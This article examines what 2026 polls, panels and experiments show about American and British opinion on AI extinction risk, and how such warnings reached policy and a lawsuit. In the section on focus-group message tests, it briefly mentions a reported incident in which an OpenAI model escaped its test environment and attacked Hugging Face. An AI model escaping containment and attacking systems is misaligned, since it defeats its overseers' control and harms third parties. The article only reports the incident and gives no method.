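Someone who sees a moderate risk isn't necessarily terrified. The word "now" implies that most Americans felt differently before, which a single poll can't show. "Buying" implies that AI leaders' warnings were the cause. About half of the respondents thought AI leaders believe their own warnings, but people can think a speaker is sincere and still disagree, or may have been worried before the speaker said anything.

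### The same question before and after

To show that coverage changed opinion, a pollster has to ask similar people the same question shortly before and after it. Even then, another event in between may have caused the change. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI is rare, and names the polling company YouGov as one of the few sources.

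YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 American adults how concerned they were that AI might end the human race. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

The 19-point change among liberals is too large to be sampling error. Even if each poll included only 300 liberals, the margin of error on the change would be about eight percentage points. But the polls were about three years apart. A steady rise over that period would be about half a point a month, so almost all of it could have happened before anyone had heard of Coxon. In those three years people also started using AI at work, read about job losses and learned that AI agents had broken into real companies' systems.

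Conservatives' answers also count against the idea that the warnings moved the public as a whole. The warnings were in the news for everyone, yet conservatives were no more concerned than in 2023. The warnings may have affected only people ready to believe them, or liberals may have changed their minds for other reasons.

Quinnipiac University asked Americans both before and after the September warnings whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In March 2026, 55 percent expected more harm, up 11 points since April 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). Over the same period, the share who expected more harm than good in education rose from 54 to 64 percent (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). After the warnings, the figure for daily life was 53 percent (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Americans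 had therefore become more pessimistic about AI in the year before the warnings, and the warnings didn't visibly add to that pessimism.

The September poll also found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about future AI systems threatening human survival (38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat). Quinnipiac gives no earlier figure for this question, so concern may have jumped in September or been high all year. The steady answers about daily life don't show which, because people can become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make their daily lives worse.

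Other polls from that month have the same weakness. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presented its results as following a week of warnings, which doesn't show that the warnings caused the worry. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) shows that worry was already growing, since Pew did its interviews in June.

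Asking the same people twice is better still. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 1,241 Americans who answered in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. The table covers everyone in each round, including a few people who took part only once.

| | February–March | June–July | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |
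| Government regulates AI too little | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |

Only the first change is too large for chance to easily explain. Among people who answered both times, opposition to data centres rose by 12.5 points (interval 9.0 to 16.1). This interval is about a quarter narrower than the one in the table because following the same people removes the risk that the second sample happened to contain more opponents.

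The panel shows that people's opinions on a concrete local matter can change quickly while their general view of AI doesn't. It doesn't show why opposition grew. The second round ended in July, so the panel can't measure the effect of the September warnings, but a third round with the same people could.

### What each question measures

In June 2026, 27 percent of American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In mid-September, 63 percent of adults saw at least a moderate risk of it, and by the end of the month 73 percent were concerned. These figures come from different questions, so the apparent steep rise may not reflect a change in opinion.

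The June figure comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). Earlier that year, YouGov asked about the end of the human race through "a technology", without naming AI.

| Poll in 2026 | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, February–March | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
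| The Argument, May–June | Belief that human extinction through AI is likely | 27% |
| The Argument, May–June | AI among the voter's top two issues | 6% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

"Likely" refers to probability, and most people would take it to mean more than 50 percent. "Concerned" is vaguer. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* points out that YouGov's question can be read as asking either how worried people are, given how probable they think extinction is, or how bad they think it would be. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent could honestly answer "very concerned", just as parents are concerned about rare diseases. Quinnipiac's wording is even easier to agree with, because "could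 potentially threaten" requires only a possibility.

The British question is similarly ambiguous. Two days after Coxon's post, YouGov (2026) asked people in Britain whether it was realistic or unrealistic to think that AI could wipe out humanity. People who put the chance at 2 percent and people who put it at 80 percent might both answer "realistic."

A question about top issues measures priority, so a low figure for AI doesn't mean that voters are indifferent to it. They may just care more about the cost of living, health care, immigration or something else. The "don't care" in The Argument's headline therefore goes too far. Still, 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely, and 25 percent thought so but didn't put AI in their top two issues. That leaves only about 2 percent who thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue, or one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely.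 The other 4 percent or so who named AI didn't think it was likely to wipe out humanity, and presumably had jobs or other harms in mind.

Changing a poll's wording doesn't always change its results. In 2023, after criticism of an earlier poll, YouGov removed a preceding question that mentioned profound risks and added the option to answer that AI couldn't end humanity. Concern hardly changed. In the revised poll, 18 percent were very concerned and 28 percent somewhat concerned, while 10 percent thought it impossible. Readers who correctly identify a loaded question may therefore be wrong to assume that it altered the result.

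The answers a poll offers can have a larger effect. Politico asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, and 48 percent preferred a pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is to continue would apparently settle for something in between, as CBS also found.

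Pollsters can also ask people to rank dangers instead of rating each one. Most of CBS's respondents worried about AI acting on its own, but when Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 33 percent chose autonomous AI and 52 percent humans using AI to do harm. Both results can be accurate. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let 1,128 Americans choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55 percent chose nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic. People answering such a question weigh AI against other dangers, whereas a poll about AI asks them to consider it alone.

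### Liberals and conservatives

The gap between political camps also depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, a ten-point gap. The share who were almost certain was the same in both groups. A few days later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of Independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", a 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans.

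Part of the difference may come from the polls' different thresholds for concern. Someone who sees a moderate risk counts as worried in the first poll but might not choose "very serious" in the second. The second question also covered all AI risks, so a Democrat could have been thinking of discrimination or the power of large companies. Travis M., writing for the research project Clearer Thinking, found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

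Some of the party gap existed before September, so coverage of the autumn warnings can't have caused all of it. In YouGov's poll of February and March, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

The parties' leaders may have influenced opinion on AI. Trump has treated AI as an economic priority and dismissed warnings about existential risk, and voters often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust. If so, conservatives were following one source of testimony and liberals another, much as Levy describes viewers of Fox News and readers of the New York Times. But these polls can't separate the influence of politicians from that of the news, since most people hear politicians through the news.

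### Experiments with headlines

Experiments avoid this problem by deciding at random who sees which message, but they are less common than polls. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60 percent relied on surveys, and 12.4 percent, about 31, used experiments within surveys.

A common complaint about coverage of AI extinction risk is that dramatic stories about the future distract people from present problems such as biased software. The editors of Nature raised it in 2023, when they called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this the distraction hypothesis. They tested it in one of the largest studies of such coverage, which comprised three online experiments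 with 10,800 participants in total. They had published their plans in advance, which made it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits.

Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks, at least briefly, but no less concerned about immediate harms. They were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

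The experiments are large enough to rule out a big distraction effect but not a tiny one. If each group had about 1,000 people, one experiment could measure a difference between two groups to within about four percentage points, and the three together would be more precise. Reading headlines in an online survey also involves much less exposure than weeks of front-page coverage, and nothing in the survey competes for the reader's attention. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Emma Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

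### Messages that campaigners test

Other researchers test messages because they want to persuade people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement, and suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. They report that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health, and they tested messages on 1,063 people. Two of the four researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public awareness of AI risk, so they have an interest in finding messages that work. That needn't bias the results, since the campaign would waste money if it misjudged which messages work.

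Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups the company ran in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. The groups were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

In the first round, Engagious tested a script that used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", and participants no longer saw talk of future dangers as fearmongering.

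This fits YouGov's finding that concern rose only among liberals, and an incident could plausibly persuade people who distrust the messenger. But it is weak evidence of cause, because Engagious didn't randomly assign people to scripts. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The summary doesn't give the number of participants, the effect size or the sponsor, and its advice on building "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails" suggests a client who wants them.

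The Hugging Face attack was well known to people who followed AI, but most participants hadn't heard of it before the session, from the news or anywhere else. In the first round, participants supported the six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

For readers, the most important limit of such tests is that they measure how persuasive a message is, not whether it is true. Greater concern after a message, like that of the Harvard audience after hearing Soares speak, shows that the message was persuasive. When campaigners have chosen the most effective of several wordings, readers should expect to find it convincing, which is a reason to examine the evidence behind it separately.

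### When a warning reaches policy

Examples of a warning followed by a political event are easy to find. On 16 September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported the Politico poll and a call by Senator Chris Van Hollen to "pump the brakes" until there are rules to prevent grave harm. He made the call a week after Coxon's warning, but he mentions neither Coxon nor the poll in the reported remarks, and he may have held that view for years.

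The order of events alone can be misleading. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, the year after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI. But the European Commission had proposed the law in 2021, so the statement can't have been the reason for it.

A speech, bill or court filing that names a warning is better evidence that the warning influenced policy. The 2023 statement has this kind of evidence. António Guterres cited the experts' alarm within two weeks. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement aloud in the European Parliament and proposed an international panel to advise governments on AI. *Big bang, low bar* reports that existential risk had also come up in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November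 2023.

In these cases, a single widely reported sentence reached people with power and gave them words to use, but there is no proof that it changed any decision. Politicians also quote warnings to support what they already want to do. To find out whether a warning changed a decision, a historian would need further evidence, such as minutes in which officials replace one plan with another because of it.

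A lawsuit in San Francisco is a clearer example of people putting a warning to use. Claims Journal reports that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November 2026 (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. They cite company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

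The lawsuit uses the warnings in its argument, so they clearly influenced the filing. Their influence on policy is uncertain, because anyone can file a lawsuit and a judge may reject it. The lawsuit also adds no evidence that the warnings are true, since it only repeats them. It does weaken the idea that warnings of extinction are free advertising for AI companies, since these warnings are now evidence against the companies.

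Officials can also cite warnings to reject them. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The Lords still accepted that catastrophic risks can't be ruled out.

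The Lords' worry about distraction is more reasonable when applied to parliaments than to newspaper readers. People can worry about two things at once, as Hoes and Gilardi found, but a parliament has limited time and a regulator has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, political agendas and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential governance agendas make existing harms less visible.

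*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little sign in policy that discussion of existential risk has displaced attention to present harms. That attention hasn't fallen as discussion of existential risk has grown, and in some cases it has grown too. This counts against the strong claim of displacement, but it doesn't rule out the weaker claim that attention to present harms would have grown faster if nobody had talked about extinction.

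### Needless alarm and unearned reassurance

Critics fear that AI coverage either frightens people about something that won't happen or leaves them calm about something that might. Nobody knows the true risk, so nobody can say for certain which is happening, but researchers can compare what the public believes with what experts believe.

The best evidence of excessive alarm is that 17 percent of Americans answered "almost certain" when asked about extinction. Only a tenth of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25 percent chance. Certainty about extinction therefore seems to be more common among the public than among researchers, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments show that headlines can push people in that direction.

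But the answer may mean less than it appears to. The question was whether AI "could" destroy humanity, so some people who were almost certain may have meant only that it is possible. Public estimates of extinction risk are also unstable, since they fell enormously when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds instead of percentages. And "moderate" has no agreed value, so a researcher who puts the risk at 5 percent might well call it moderate and be counted in the 63 percent in the headlines.

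There is little sign of panic either. YouGov's *AI* (2026) asked 1,099 Americans around the beginning of April to choose all the words that described their feelings about advances in AI. "Cautious" was the most common at 54 percent, followed by "concerned" at 47 percent, while 23 percent chose "scared". The September warnings may have raised that last figure, but it would have had to more than double for most Americans to be scared, let alone panicked.

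The case that coverage reassures people too much rests mainly on studies of its content. Zhou and colleagues and the Reuters Institute found plenty of optimism and industry influence, but they didn't measure what readers believed afterwards. In Engagious's focus groups, participants rejected many of the optimistic claims in a script promising better health, more food and a stronger economy. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so reassurance from those leaders is unlikely to convince many people. The same distrust may also lead people to dismiss an honest warning. In the Politico poll, 26 percent thought that leaders' talk of extinction was marketing.

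In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, members of the public thought an AI disaster short of extinction was much less likely by 2050 than experts did. If the experts are right, the public seems too calm about these smaller disasters, even though it may be too worried about extinction. Coverage that jumps from chatbots to extinction could encourage both mistakes, although no experiment has tested this.

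Support for regulation doesn't seem to depend on correcting either mistake. In April, months before the September warnings, 48 percent of Americans told YouGov they wanted AI to be much more regulated, and another 27 percent wanted it somewhat more regulated. At the end of September, 86 percent told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. That is 13 points more than the share concerned about human survival, so some supporters of such standards must have other reasons.
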